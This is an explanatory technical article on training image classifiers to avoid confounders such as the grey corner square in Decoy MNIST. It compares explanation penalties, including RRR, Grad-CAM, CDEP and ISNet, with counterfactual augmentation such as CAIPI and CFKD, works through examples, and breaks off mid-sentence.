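# Explanation penalties versus counterfactual augmentation on confounded image benchmarks

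## Known confounders and the two ways to train against them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed set. Developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Because training adjusts the classifier only to match the labels, it can come to rely on any feature that goes along with them. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means is called a confounder. For example, a network meant to recognise skin cancer may rely on the coloured patches that appear beside harmless moles in some photographs, and a network meant to tell water birds from land birds may rely on the water in the background.

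In causal inference, "confounder" has another meaning: a common cause of two things that correlate. In their survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the word for that meaning and using "shortcut" for the other. In their bird example, the causal confounder is the bird's own characteristics, which determine both where it lives and how people classify it. Much of the work on training methods nevertheless calls the watery background the confounder. Whether a feature counts as a confounder also depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the distraction.

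### A grey square in the corner

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced Decoy MNIST, now the standard small example of a known confounder. It is based on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and adds a grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of grey depends on the digit, so every 7 has one shade and every 3 another. In the test images, the shade is random.

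A network can classify the training images by the strokes of the digit or by the shade of the square. Both rules are right for every training image, so the classification loss, which measures only how far the answers are from the labels, is equally low for both. The labels also do not specify which feature defines the digit, so ordinary training on this loss alone (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) does nothing to favour the strokes.

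The most common of several partial explanations for why a network relies on the square is that the square is easier to learn. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, tends towards simple functions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) adds that the usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. A 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), is an extreme case. They joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck for the other, so either half of the image was enough to give the label. The trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference.

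*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes the same preference as a trade-off. A learner uses a more complex feature only when the gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity, which becomes more likely as the training data grow. On that account, more data of the same kind would not help with the corner square, because its shade already predicts every training label and the strokes would not improve the prediction.

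Ease of learning may not be the only reason networks rely on confounders. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) ties the early bias to variance, since features such as colour often account for more of the variation between images than object shape does. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), networks learn shortcut features faster, and these features still contribute more to the output after training has converged. Steinmann and colleagues point to noise as a further cause. Handwriting is sloppy and the shade of the square is exact, so the square can be the better predictor even if it is no simpler. Ross and colleagues judged that their decoy rule was not especially simple, nor the digits especially complex. Their ordinarily trained network still did better than guessing once the shades were random, so it had also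 learned something about the strokes, which shows that reliance on a confounder can be partial.

### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so both sets contain the same confounders. A network that uses only the shade of the square therefore scores at least as well on the test set as one that uses the digit.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore separate the classes by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No test on images with the same arrangement can distinguish these rules. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes to other positions, a simple network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed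 that it had learned location.

The relevant measure is therefore unconfounded test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images where the confounder is absent or assigned at random. Decoy MNIST randomises the shade of the square in its test images, so a network that relied on shade alone would be right about one time in ten. For skin photographs, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) instead leaves images with coloured patches out of the test set. Leaving the confounder out is probably the milder test, because a missing patch often just removes a cue (unless the network treats the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer), while a random shade gives wrong evidence to a network that depends on it.

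Even a good unconfounded test is a proxy. Friedrich and colleagues warn that it works only for known confounders. If the test images contain a second confounder that nobody has noticed, a network can score well by using that instead.

When a confounder naturally occurs with the label, a few training images usually break the pattern, which allows a finer measure called worst-group accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four.

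*Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of the water birds in the training data appear on water and 95% of the land birds on land, while the test images of each kind are split evenly between the two backgrounds. A network that classifies birds by background alone is right 95% of the time on new images that follow the training pattern, but only half the time on the test set, and never on water birds over land. That last group is the smallest in training, with 56 of 4,795 images, so failure on it barely affects average accuracy on data with the same distribution.

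### Confounder strength

Confounder strength, written *p*, is the fraction of training images in which the confounder agrees with the label. It is 0.95 in Waterbirds and 1.0 in Decoy MNIST. In a two-class version of MNIST with coloured digits, where 90% of one class is red and 90% of the other is green, it is 0.9.

The strength *p* at which a confounder carries no information depends on the number of classes. It is 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.1 for ten. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) uses 0.1 for the unconfounded test set in its ten-class task. A *p* of 0.5 would thus be harmless in Waterbirds but a considerable hint among ten kinds of clothing, so comparing values of *p* across datasets is risky.

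How much a method can correct using the labels alone also depends on the confounder's strength. Below 100%, some training images contradict the confounder, and a method can use them, as Sagawa and colleagues do by training on the loss of the worst group. At 100%, no training images contradict the confounder, so the information needed to correct for it has to come from another source.

Confounders vary in size, and both small and large ones can be perfect or weak predictors of the label. The square in Decoy MNIST covers about 2% of the picture, whereas the background in a bird photograph can fill most of it.

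### Masks and attribution maps

A mask is one way to supply the missing information. It marks the pixels in each image that the network should ignore. For a Decoy MNIST image, it has ones over the corner square and zeros elsewhere. Some methods instead mark the pixels the network should use, such as those of the digit. Friedrich and colleagues consider the first kind of mask easier to provide, because people can more readily point to a wrong reason than specify the right one.

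Drawing masks by hand for thousands of images is slow. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, note that software can draw them when the confounder occurs systematically or is easy to recognise, as a coloured patch is. Someone must still discover the confounder first, and it must be confined to part of the image. A colour cast covers the whole picture, so a mask that marked it would also mark the object.

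An attribution map has the same layout as a mask but is computed from the network. It scores each pixel by its importance to the network's answer on that image. The simplest kind is the input gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Other kinds use larger regions or the network's internal activations. In papers on this subject, a model's "explanation" is nearly always such a map. High scores inside the mask indicate that the network is using the confounder.

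### Changing the loss or changing the data

Training can use a mask to change either the loss or the data. An explanation penalty adds a loss term that grows when the attribution map assigns importance to masked pixels. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training images that keep their labels but have different content in the masked region.

Ross and colleagues introduced the penalty on input gradients together with Decoy MNIST. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced the augmentation method as part of CAIPI, a procedure in which a person reviews a model's predictions along with their explanations. When a prediction is right for the wrong reasons, correcting the label doesn't help because the label is already correct. Instead, the person marks the parts of the input that should not have affected the prediction, and the procedure generates copies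 with those parts altered, which Teso and Kersting call counterexamples. In Decoy MNIST, a counterexample might be a 7 whose corner square has the shade used for 3s, still labelled 7.

Both methods can start from the same masks, and it is not obvious which uses them better. Ross and colleagues had reasons to prefer the penalty. With a penalty, the developer does not have to decide what should replace the confounder, a decision that may require domain knowledge. The penalty is also soft, so if a mask is imprecise, the network can still use a penalized pixel that turns out to matter.

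A gradient penalty constrains only the network's local sensitivity at the training images. Suppose the output, plotted against the shade of the square, is flat around each of the ten training shades but jumps somewhere between them. The gradient at every training image is then zero, so the penalty is zero, yet replacing the shade of a 7 with that of a 3 still changes the answer. Heo and colleagues produced a similar failure with a small network and two-dimensional data in which only the horizontal coordinate should matter. With the penalty, the boundary between the classes was nearly vertical near each training point, as it should be, but curved between the points. It straightened only when they also smoothed the whole model strongly by penalizing large parameters. Such smoothing also restricts how the model can respond to the features it should use.

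Dembinsky and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimize for it. Agreement between an attribution map and a mask measures what the network uses, so training on it directly may improve the map more than the network's behaviour.

Counterfactual augmentation adds new images to the training set. If every Decoy MNIST image gains one copy with a random shade, confounder strength falls from 100% to 55%, because the shade agrees with the label in every original but in only one in ten copies. Relying on the shade now causes training errors that relying on the strokes would avoid. The method doesn't use attribution maps, so it works with any kind of model. Friedrich and colleagues call its influence indirect because it requires the network to generalize to extra images and doesn't act directly on its internal representations.

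But the augmented copies cover only the changes that somebody thought to make, and the original images, confounder included, stay in the training set. Large masked regions are especially difficult because they can be filled in so many ways. Heo and colleagues analyze a simple linear case in which many irrelevant features all equal the label and the augmentation adds independent noise to each. Averaging over enough features cancels the noise, so their mean still predicts the label, and the fitted model relies on it more heavily as the number of features grows. A background that fills most of a photograph could cause this kind of problem, while a corner square would not.

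Theory alone does not settle which method gives higher unconfounded accuracy from the same masks, so the experiments must first establish this. They must also show how the answer depends on the confounder's strength, its size, and whether a mask can separate it from the object. Finally, they must test whether the two methods work better together than either does alone. Heo and colleagues expect that they will, because they see the methods' weaknesses as complementary.

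## Penalizing the explanation: input gradients, relevance and activation maps

Explanation penalties share one outline and differ in the attribution map they use. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the training loss as

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),\,y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\,\text{expl}_X\big)$$

The first term is the prediction loss, normally cross-entropy. For each image, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The second term compares the network's attribution map, expl<sub>θ</sub>(X), with a target the developer supplies. For a confounder, the target is zero importance throughout the masked region. The weight of the second term relative to the first is λ.

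Gradient descent lowers the penalty by changing the network's parameters θ, which determine both the map and the predictions. The map must therefore be differentiable with respect to θ. This rules out LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a small separate model to many altered copies of an image.

### Squared input gradients

The oldest of these penalties uses the input gradient. Most papers call it RRR, for "right for the right reasons", though Heo and colleagues call it Grad-Reg. Ross and colleagues define it as

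$$s_n=\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk},\qquad L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\Big)^2$$

Here *n* runs over images, *d* over pixels and *k* over the *K* classes. *A* is the mask and ŷ is the predicted probability. For each image, the training program runs the network forward and adds the logarithms of all *K* probabilities to get *s<sub>n</sub>*. It then uses a backward pass to find the derivative of *s<sub>n</sub>* with respect to each pixel. Multiplying by the mask discards the derivatives outside it, and the penalty is the sum of the squares of the rest. A second backward pass finds how each parameter affects the total.

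Ross and colleagues also considered making gradients large on the relevant pixels, but rejected this because nobody knows in advance how large they should be, and in many good models they are small for images far from the boundary between classes. Shrinking the irrelevant gradients avoids both problems. It also lets a developer mask only some of the images, because an image whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to the penalty. A mask of all ones discourages sensitivity to every pixel, which can improve generalization but doesn't target the confounder specifically.

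### A worked example

A logistic model with two input features is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, one feature describes a digit's strokes, the other describes the shade of the corner square, and both equal 1 for a certain image. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score *z*, and predicts the correct class with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>).

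Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the weight on the shade is 2. A probability of 0.9 requires a score of about 2.2, so the weight on the strokes is only about 0.2 and the model relies almost entirely on the confounder. The derivatives of its two log-probabilities, log *p* and log(1 − *p*), with respect to the shade are (1 − 0.9) × 2 = 0.2 and −0.9 × 2 = −1.8. They sum to −1.6, and squaring this gives a penalty of 2.56.

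A second model lowers the weight on the shade to 0.1 and raises the weight on the strokes to 2.1. Its score and prediction are the same as the first model's, so the cross-entropy is still −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The summed gradient falls to −0.8 × 0.1 = −0.08 and the penalty to 0.0064, which is 400 times smaller. If the shade switches from 1 to −1, the first model's probability for the correct class drops to 0.14, while the second model's drops only to 0.88.

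The table below shows how the total loss, cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty, depends on λ. The last row is for a less confident model with the same small weight on the shade.

| Model | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade weight 2, *p* = 0.9 | 0.131 | 2.67 | 256 |
| Shade weight 0.1, *p* = 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.745 |
| Shade weight 0.1, *p* = 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.551 |

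With λ at 0.01, moving the weight from the shade to the strokes lowers the loss by only 0.026, so a model might keep relying on the confounder if the strokes were even slightly harder to use. With λ at 1, the reduction is far larger than the cross-entropy. With λ at 100, the least confident model has the lowest loss of the three, although its prediction is worse and its weight on the shade is no smaller. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend a λ that gives the two terms similar magnitudes, which would be about 0.04 for the first model.

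Lower confidence reduces the penalty because the gradient contains the factor 1 − 2*p*. With *K* classes and class scores *z<sub>k</sub>*, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_k = \sum_{k}\big(1-K\hat y_k\big)\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}$$

Every factor is zero when all classes have equal probability, so the network then incurs no penalty, however strongly its scores depend on the square. Predictions are usually nearly uniform when training starts, so the penalty starts small and grows as the network becomes confident.

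The formula also helps explain why Ross and colleagues penalize log-probabilities, which worked best in their experiments. The gradient of the probability itself is *p*(1 − *p*) times the weight. With a shade weight of 2, that is 0.18 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, so a penalty on it would fade as the network became sure of its answer. The summed log-probabilities give gradients of −1.6 and −1.96 at the same two points. Ross and colleagues found the sum slightly more stable than the logarithm of the largest probability alone. At a probability of 0.9, the winning class contributes 0.2 to the sum's gradient and the losing class contributes −1.8.

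### Grad-CAM maps

Input gradients score individual pixels and can be very noisy in deep networks. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) moved the penalty from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, that shows where its pattern appears. The channels in the last convolutional layer represent fairly abstract patterns and still show roughly where they occur.

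Grad-CAM turns this layer into an attribution map. After running the image forward, the program finds the derivative of one class score with respect to every activation in the layer. It averages the derivatives over each channel *h<sub>m</sub>* to get one weight α<sub>m</sub>, adds up the weighted channels, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$G=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m h_m\Big)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The program then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image. In the version called RRR-G, as Friedrich and colleagues write it, the penalty normalizes this map and squares what lies inside the mask *M*:

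$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_n\big(M_n\,\mathrm{norm}(G_n)\big)^2$$

Schramowski and colleagues' own formula keeps the form of RRR but takes the derivatives with respect to the activations *h* instead of the pixels, and adds weights for unequal class sizes. It therefore penalizes sensitivity to an activation even where the activation is zero. The Grad-CAM version multiplies sensitivity by activation and adds across channels, so opposite contributions can cancel. Two papers' results for a Grad-CAM penalty may therefore come from models trained with different penalties.

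Enlarging the grid blurs the map. Friedrich and colleagues' network for Decoy MNIST has two layers of 5-by-5 filters, each followed by pooling. With ordinary 2-by-2 pooling, its last convolutional layer reduces a 28-by-28 image to an 8-by-8 grid. Each cell then covers 3.5 by 3.5 pixels, so the 4-by-4 corner square is about one cell wide, and interpolation spreads that cell's value into its neighbours. In VGG16, the larger network they use for skin photographs, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so precise mask edges are of little use.

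A cell's position on the grid also only roughly indicates which part of the image it responds to. In the small network, each cell depends on a 14-by-14 patch of the image, so a cell that lies outside the mask on the enlarged map can still respond to part of the grey square.

In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) raise the more serious objection that training on Grad-CAM can produce maps with a clean background while the background still affects the output. Grad-CAM's averaging step could cause this. Later layers may respond strongly to a pattern in the corner but hardly at all, or in the opposite direction, to the same pattern elsewhere. The channel's average weight and the map in the corner can then both be close to zero even though the network depends on the square. The final ReLU also discards evidence against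 the class, and the confounder may act as such evidence.

### Contextual decomposition

CDEP, short for contextual decomposition explanation penalization, measures how much the masked region contributes to the output without taking derivatives with respect to the pixels. Rieger and colleagues split the vector of class scores *g*(*x*) into two parts:

$$g(x)=\beta(x)+\gamma(x)$$

The part β comes from the masked region and γ contains everything else, so at the input β holds the masked pixels and γ holds the others. The method applies each convolution to the two parts separately and divides the layer's constant term between them, so the two results still add up to the original output.

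A ReLU's output for a sum is not generally the sum of its outputs for each term, so splitting that output between β and γ requires a convention. A common rule sets β to what the unit would output from the region alone and assigns the remainder to γ. If the region contributes 3 to a unit and the rest of the image contributes −2, the unit outputs 1, with β = 3 and γ = −2. If the region contributes −2 and the rest contributes 3, the output is again 1, but β = 0 and γ = 1. The region has reduced the output from 3 to 1, but this effect is counted in γ, which the penalty does not cover.

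After the last layer, the penalty compares β with its target for every marked group of pixels *S*:

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_i\sum_S\big\lVert\beta(x_{i,S})-\text{expl}_{x_{i,S}}\big\rVert_1$$

For a confounder the target is zero, so the penalty is the absolute size of the region's contribution. Rieger and colleagues also describe converting the scores to probabilities with a softmax before the comparison. As the contribution shrinks, the slope of an absolute penalty stays constant, whereas the slope of a squared penalty such as RRR approaches zero.

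Because *S* can be any group of pixels, CDEP can address some confounders that no ordinary mask can isolate. In a version of MNIST where each digit has its own colour, colour and shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, but not those of larger groups. RRR cannot make this distinction, because penalizing the gradient at a stroke pixel discourages the model from using either the pixel's colour or its part in the shape.

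### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), also works through the network one layer at a time, but from the output back to the image. It starts with the score of one class and divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions. If unit *k* has the input total *z<sub>k</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>jk</sub>a<sub>j</sub>*, the relevance of each input *j* is

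$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k+\mathrm{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\,R_k$$

With ε at zero, a unit with relevance 8 and inputs contributing 3 and 1 passes 6 and 2 back to them. These values can become very large when large contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.99, they total 0.01, and a relevance of 1 becomes 300 and −299. Setting ε to 0.01, as Bassi and colleagues do, halves both numbers. In ReLU networks, the rule without ε gives the same map as multiplying each input gradient by its pixel value, so it is ε that makes these maps less noisy than gradients in a deep network.

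Bassi and colleagues train on these maps in a method called ISNet. Its masks mark the object, and its penalty covers everything outside. The penalty therefore applies even to background confounders that nobody has noticed, whereas a corner-square mask marks only one confounder. However, the network also loses any legitimately useful background information, and the method does nothing about confounders on the object itself.

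The loss is (1 − *P*) times the classification loss plus *P* times the map loss, where *P* lies between 0 and 1 and does the work of λ. To compute the main part of the map loss, the program

1. takes the absolute value of every relevance score;
2. divides the map by the average score on the object;
3. sets the object's own scores to zero;
4. pools the background scores into one number *r* per colour channel, giving more weight to the largest ones;
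5. charges ln(1 + *r*), at the usual settings, and averages over all maps.

If the pooled background score equals the average score on the object, *r* is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If it is a tenth of that average, the penalty is 0.095. The division in the second step matters because, as Heo and colleagues point out, a network can reduce an unnormalized penalty by shrinking all its importance scores, including the relevant ones. In ISNet, shrinking all the scores leaves *r* unchanged. A second loss term grows when the object's total relevance leaves a preset range, which prevents the maps from vanishing or growing without limit.

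ISNet needs a separate relevance map for every class. Suppose a grey square makes the network choose 7, and training removes the square's relevance from the map for 7 only. The network can still choose 7 by using the square to lower the scores of the other nine digits. Penalizing both positive and negative relevance in all ten maps prevents this, but the computation needed for training grows with the number of classes.

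Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of maps to one or two per image. One variant propagates all the class scores together. Positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another, so it adds a second map with only the positive contributions. Another variant explains ln(*P<sub>c</sub>*/(1 − *P<sub>c</sub>*)), where *P<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of the lowest-scoring class. That probability depends on every class score, so one map can show the background's effect on any of them.

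### Influence functions and rewards

Right for the Better Reasons (RBR), which Shao and colleagues proposed as an extension of RRR, multiplies the input gradient by an influence function. An influence function estimates how the learned parameters would change if a training image changed slightly. Friedrich and colleagues write the penalty as

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_n\sum_d\big(M_{nd}\,I^{\text{IF}}_{nd}\,I^{\text{IG}}_{nd}\big)^2$$

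The first factor after the mask is a simplified influence function, built from the derivative of the loss with respect to both pixels and parameters. The second is the input gradient, which Friedrich and colleagues abbreviate as IG (in other papers, IG often means integrated gradients, a different method). The penalty multiplies the two factors, so a masked pixel can keep a large input gradient with little penalty if its estimated influence on the parameters is near zero.

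Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) rewards attention to the right region. Its mask marks the object, and in Friedrich and colleagues' implementation the loss is the average squared difference between the normalized Grad-CAM map and that mask:

$$L_{\text{exp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\big(\mathrm{norm}(G_n)-M_n\big)^2$$

Friedrich and colleagues say that such a reward cannot guarantee that the network avoids a confounder. Their formula discourages attention to the grey square, because every pixel outside the digit has a target of zero. But the square covers only 16 of the 784 pixels, so a network can greatly reduce the loss by matching the rest of the mask. The target also assigns equal importance to the whole object, even if one small part is enough to identify the class.

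### What each penalty needs from the network

| Penalty | Mask marks | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | confounder | a differentiable model |
| RRR-G | confounder | a convolutional layer that preserves position |
| CDEP | confounder, or any group of pixels | a decomposition rule for every type of layer |
| ISNet | object | a relevance rule for every type of layer |
| RBR | confounder | derivatives with respect to pixels and parameters together |
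| HINT | object | a convolutional layer, in the Grad-CAM version |

RRR is the easiest to add to an existing model, but it requires the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues object that every component must then be twice differentiable and that memory use more than doubles. The differentiability requirement is less restrictive than it sounds, since Ross and colleagues used ReLUs, which have a kink at zero, without difficulty. CDEP needs only the usual forward and backward pass, and a developer can freeze the early layers of a pre-trained network and adjust the rest with little computation. Rieger and colleagues therefore expected it to need little extra memory, but Friedrich and colleagues found that it needed the most GPU capacity of the methods they compared.

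The original ISNet code supported three network designs. *Faster ISNet* adds a general implementation for any network built with ReLUs, which removes most of the work of writing rules for individual layers.

### Away from the training images

In the logistic example, the gradient reveals a lot about the whole model, because the same weight determines the shade's effect on every image. A deep network has no such weight. With ReLUs, its scores are linear within small regions of image space, and the slope can change at each border. RRR flattens the scores in the direction of the masked pixels within the region that contains a training image, but it sets no minimum size for that region.

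In Decoy MNIST's training images, the square beside a 7 is at grey level 80 and the square beside a 3 is at 180, on a scale from 0 to 255. The flat region around a training image of a 7 would have to extend 100 grey levels to include the same 7 with a 3's square.

CDEP and relevance propagation are less local because they measure the region's contribution at its current pixel values, not just the effect of a tiny change. They still measure it only for the shades that occur with each digit in training. They can also miss a dependence that a gradient would detect. Under the LRP rule above, a black pixel with value zero has zero relevance, even if the network would respond strongly to a lighter one. Bassi and colleagues use a different rule in the first layer that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, and it improved accuracy in their preliminary tests.

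Bassi and colleagues argue that the invariance learned from an input-gradient penalty, though local, can carry over to new images. Heo and colleagues' two-dimensional example suggests that this may require strong smoothing. Training with any of these penalties doesn't test whether the invariance carries over, because it doesn't involve showing the network images in which the confounder has changed.

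## Adding counterexamples: how the marked region is changed

Counterexamples add images in which the masked region has been changed, which training with an explanation penalty lacks. The region's new content ranges from a random shade of grey to a scene produced by a generative model, and the choice affects what the network can still learn from the confounder.

### The CAIPI loop

Teso and Kersting's *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) presents CAIPI as a loop around an ordinary classifier:

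1. The program trains the classifier on the labelled images.
2. It picks an unlabelled image, typically one the classifier is unsure about, predicts its label and explains the prediction with LIME.
3. A person checks the label and the explanation.
4. The program adds the image and any counterexamples to the training set, then returns to step 1 until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

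LIME gives each component of the image, such as a patch, a weight for its contribution to the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the person only corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks every component that has a nonzero weight but should not affect the prediction. The program then makes *c* copies of the image for each marked component, so three marked components and *c* = 5 give 15 copies. If LIME fails to show a confounder, the person doesn't mark it and the program makes no copies for it.

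The program can randomize the marked component, set it to another value, or replace it with the same component from another training image of the same class. The last option does not remove a confounder that is perfectly correlated with the class. In Decoy MNIST, for example, a square taken from another 7 has the same shade, so the replacement would have to come from an image of a different class.

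Comparisons with explanation penalties usually leave out the interactive loop. In their own test on images of clothing, Teso and Kersting made 1, 3 or 5 copies of every training image, with no person involved. Friedrich and colleagues add one randomized copy per image, which doubles the training data. Training on Decoy MNIST then took 178 seconds instead of 96, compared with 492 for RRR. A "CAIPI" result in such a comparison therefore measures the effect of a larger training set and gives little evidence of how well people find confounders.

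### Why same-label copies work

Teso and Kersting justify adding the copies by considering a linear classifier. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of two features, the strokes of a digit and the shade of the square. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, requires every training image to score at least 1 on the correct side. If two copies of one digit have shades 0.3 and 0.7 and both score exactly 1, then 0.3 times the shade's weight must equal 0.7 times that weight, so the weight must be zero.

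Copies that score well above 1 impose no such constraint. In the longer 2018 version of their paper, Teso and Kersting therefore suggest generating only "adversarial" copies, meaning those that would influence the current model.

The procedure runs with any classifier but works better with some than with others. Teso and Kersting tried it on 5-by-5 images in four colours, where two rules gave the same labels: the four corners match, or the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. Corrections steered an SVM with an L1 penalty, which favours a few nonzero weights, towards whichever rule the experimenters chose. They had little effect on an SVM with an L2 penalty, which tends to spread weight over many features.

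### How far copies dilute the confounder

Suppose the shade matches the label in every original image and each of *c* copies gets one of the ten shades at random. The match rate over the enlarged training set is

$$\frac{1+0.1c}{1+c}=0.1+\frac{0.9}{1+c}$$

| Copies per image | Match rate | Odds of the matching digit against any one other digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 4.3 to 1 |
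| 5 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |

The rate for an uninformative shade is 0.1. The first copy removes half of the excess over that rate, and each later copy removes less than the one before. The first copy also brought most of the gain in test accuracy in Teso and Kersting's experiment.

The odds in the last column show why the confounded originals still matter. Some handwritten digits could be either a 3 or an 8. With one copy per image, such a digit is eleven times as likely to be a 3 as an 8 if it has the shade used for 3s. A network that uses the shade to settle doubtful cases will therefore have a lower training loss than one that ignores it. Random copies turn the shade from a perfect cue into a weak one, which still helps most where the strokes are hard to read.

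Choosing the shades deliberately would be more efficient than choosing them at random. Adding nine copies of each image, one in each of the other shades, brings the match rate to exactly 0.1, while adding nine copies in random shades leaves it at 0.19. With two classes and two backgrounds, adding one copy of each image on the opposite background gives a match rate of 0.5, however strong the confounder was originally.

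This arithmetic assumes that a network cannot tell copies from originals. Teso and Kersting say only that they randomized the decoy pixels. If every pixel in the square gets its own random value, the copies have speckled squares and the originals have uniform ones. A network could then rely on the shade when the square is uniform and read the strokes when it is speckled. That rule would fit all the training data but fail on test images, whose squares are uniform but have random shades.

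Incomplete masks cause a similar problem. When Friedrich and colleagues test masks that cover half of the square, the other half keeps its original shade in every copy, so the match rate for that half stays at 1 however many copies there are.

The confounder also stays strong when only a few images have masks. If 600 of 60,000 training images have masks and each gets one copy, the shade still matches the label in 99.1% of the enlarged set. *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Slany, 2025) uses the term "catastrophic feedback forgetting" for cases where a person's corrections carry too little weight to affect the trained model's predictions. More copies of the corrected images, or a larger weight on each, would help. But Teso and Kersting suggest giving copies less weight when the corrections are unreliable, which weakens the confounder less. At half weight, one copy of every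 training image lowers the match rate only to 70%.

### Swapped and generated regions

A random grey can plausibly replace a corner square, but not a lake behind a bird. Background swapping uses a mask to cut out the object and paste it onto the background of another image, keeping the object's label. The choice of the other image also matters, because in Waterbirds a water bird pasted onto another water bird's background will nearly always still be on water. A more drastic related method trains on the foreground alone.

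Generative models can fill the region with something more realistic than noise. Friedrich and colleagues point to work by Lang and colleagues, whose generative network produces realistic variants of an image by altering its learned style features. Slany found that generative models made counterexamples more plausible and improved CAIPI's performance on images.

Any fill can introduce its own cue. Schramowski and colleagues found that the same uncorrected leaf classifier scored 81% when they filled the test backgrounds with the average colour of the non-leaf regions, but 50% when they used the average colour of the whole images.

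Even plausible copies can be unhelpful. Slany analysed random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, and found that counterexamples made the decision boundary more likely to change but did not always improve predictions. In a simulation, a filter that excluded outliers from copying could separate helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

### Counterfactuals with a teacher

The recipes so far start from a known confounder. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use the trained classifier to find the confounder. For each training image, their method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), picks a different label. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then makes a small, realistic change that leads the classifier to predict that label. The change in the resulting image,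 called a counterfactual, reveals something the classifier relies on.

A teacher compares the counterfactual with the original and decides whether the feature that defines the class has changed. For example, the task might be to recognise smiling faces, with a copyright tag as the confounder. If the tag has changed but the expression hasn't, the counterfactual is false, and CFKD adds it to the training set with its original label. If the expression has changed, the counterfactual is true. In the paper's text, CFKD also adds true counterfactuals, with the target label, but in its pseudocode it adds only the false ones. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

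The teacher can be a person, a second network trained on data without the confounder, or a program with a mask that has +1 on the relevant pixels and −1 elsewhere. The program multiplies the mask by the absolute change in each pixel, sums the results and decides by the sign of the total. As a control, Bender and colleagues used a teacher that decided at random, and the classifier fell to chance performance. The other three teachers all improved the classifier, so the gain came from their knowledge and not from the extra images alone.

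The generator matters as much as the teacher. Bender and colleagues tested four generators on images of a square whose brightness defines the class, with background brightness as the confounder. The original classifier averaged 51.1% over the four combinations of class and confounder. CFKD raised this to 94.5% with their preferred generator but left it at 51.1% with another, ACE. They say that some generators favour changes to small features or fail to find a change. A generator that never alters the confounder produces no counterexamples for it.

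### Three perturbation methods

Heo and colleagues also let the classifier influence the change, but confine it to the mask. Their starting point is the loss

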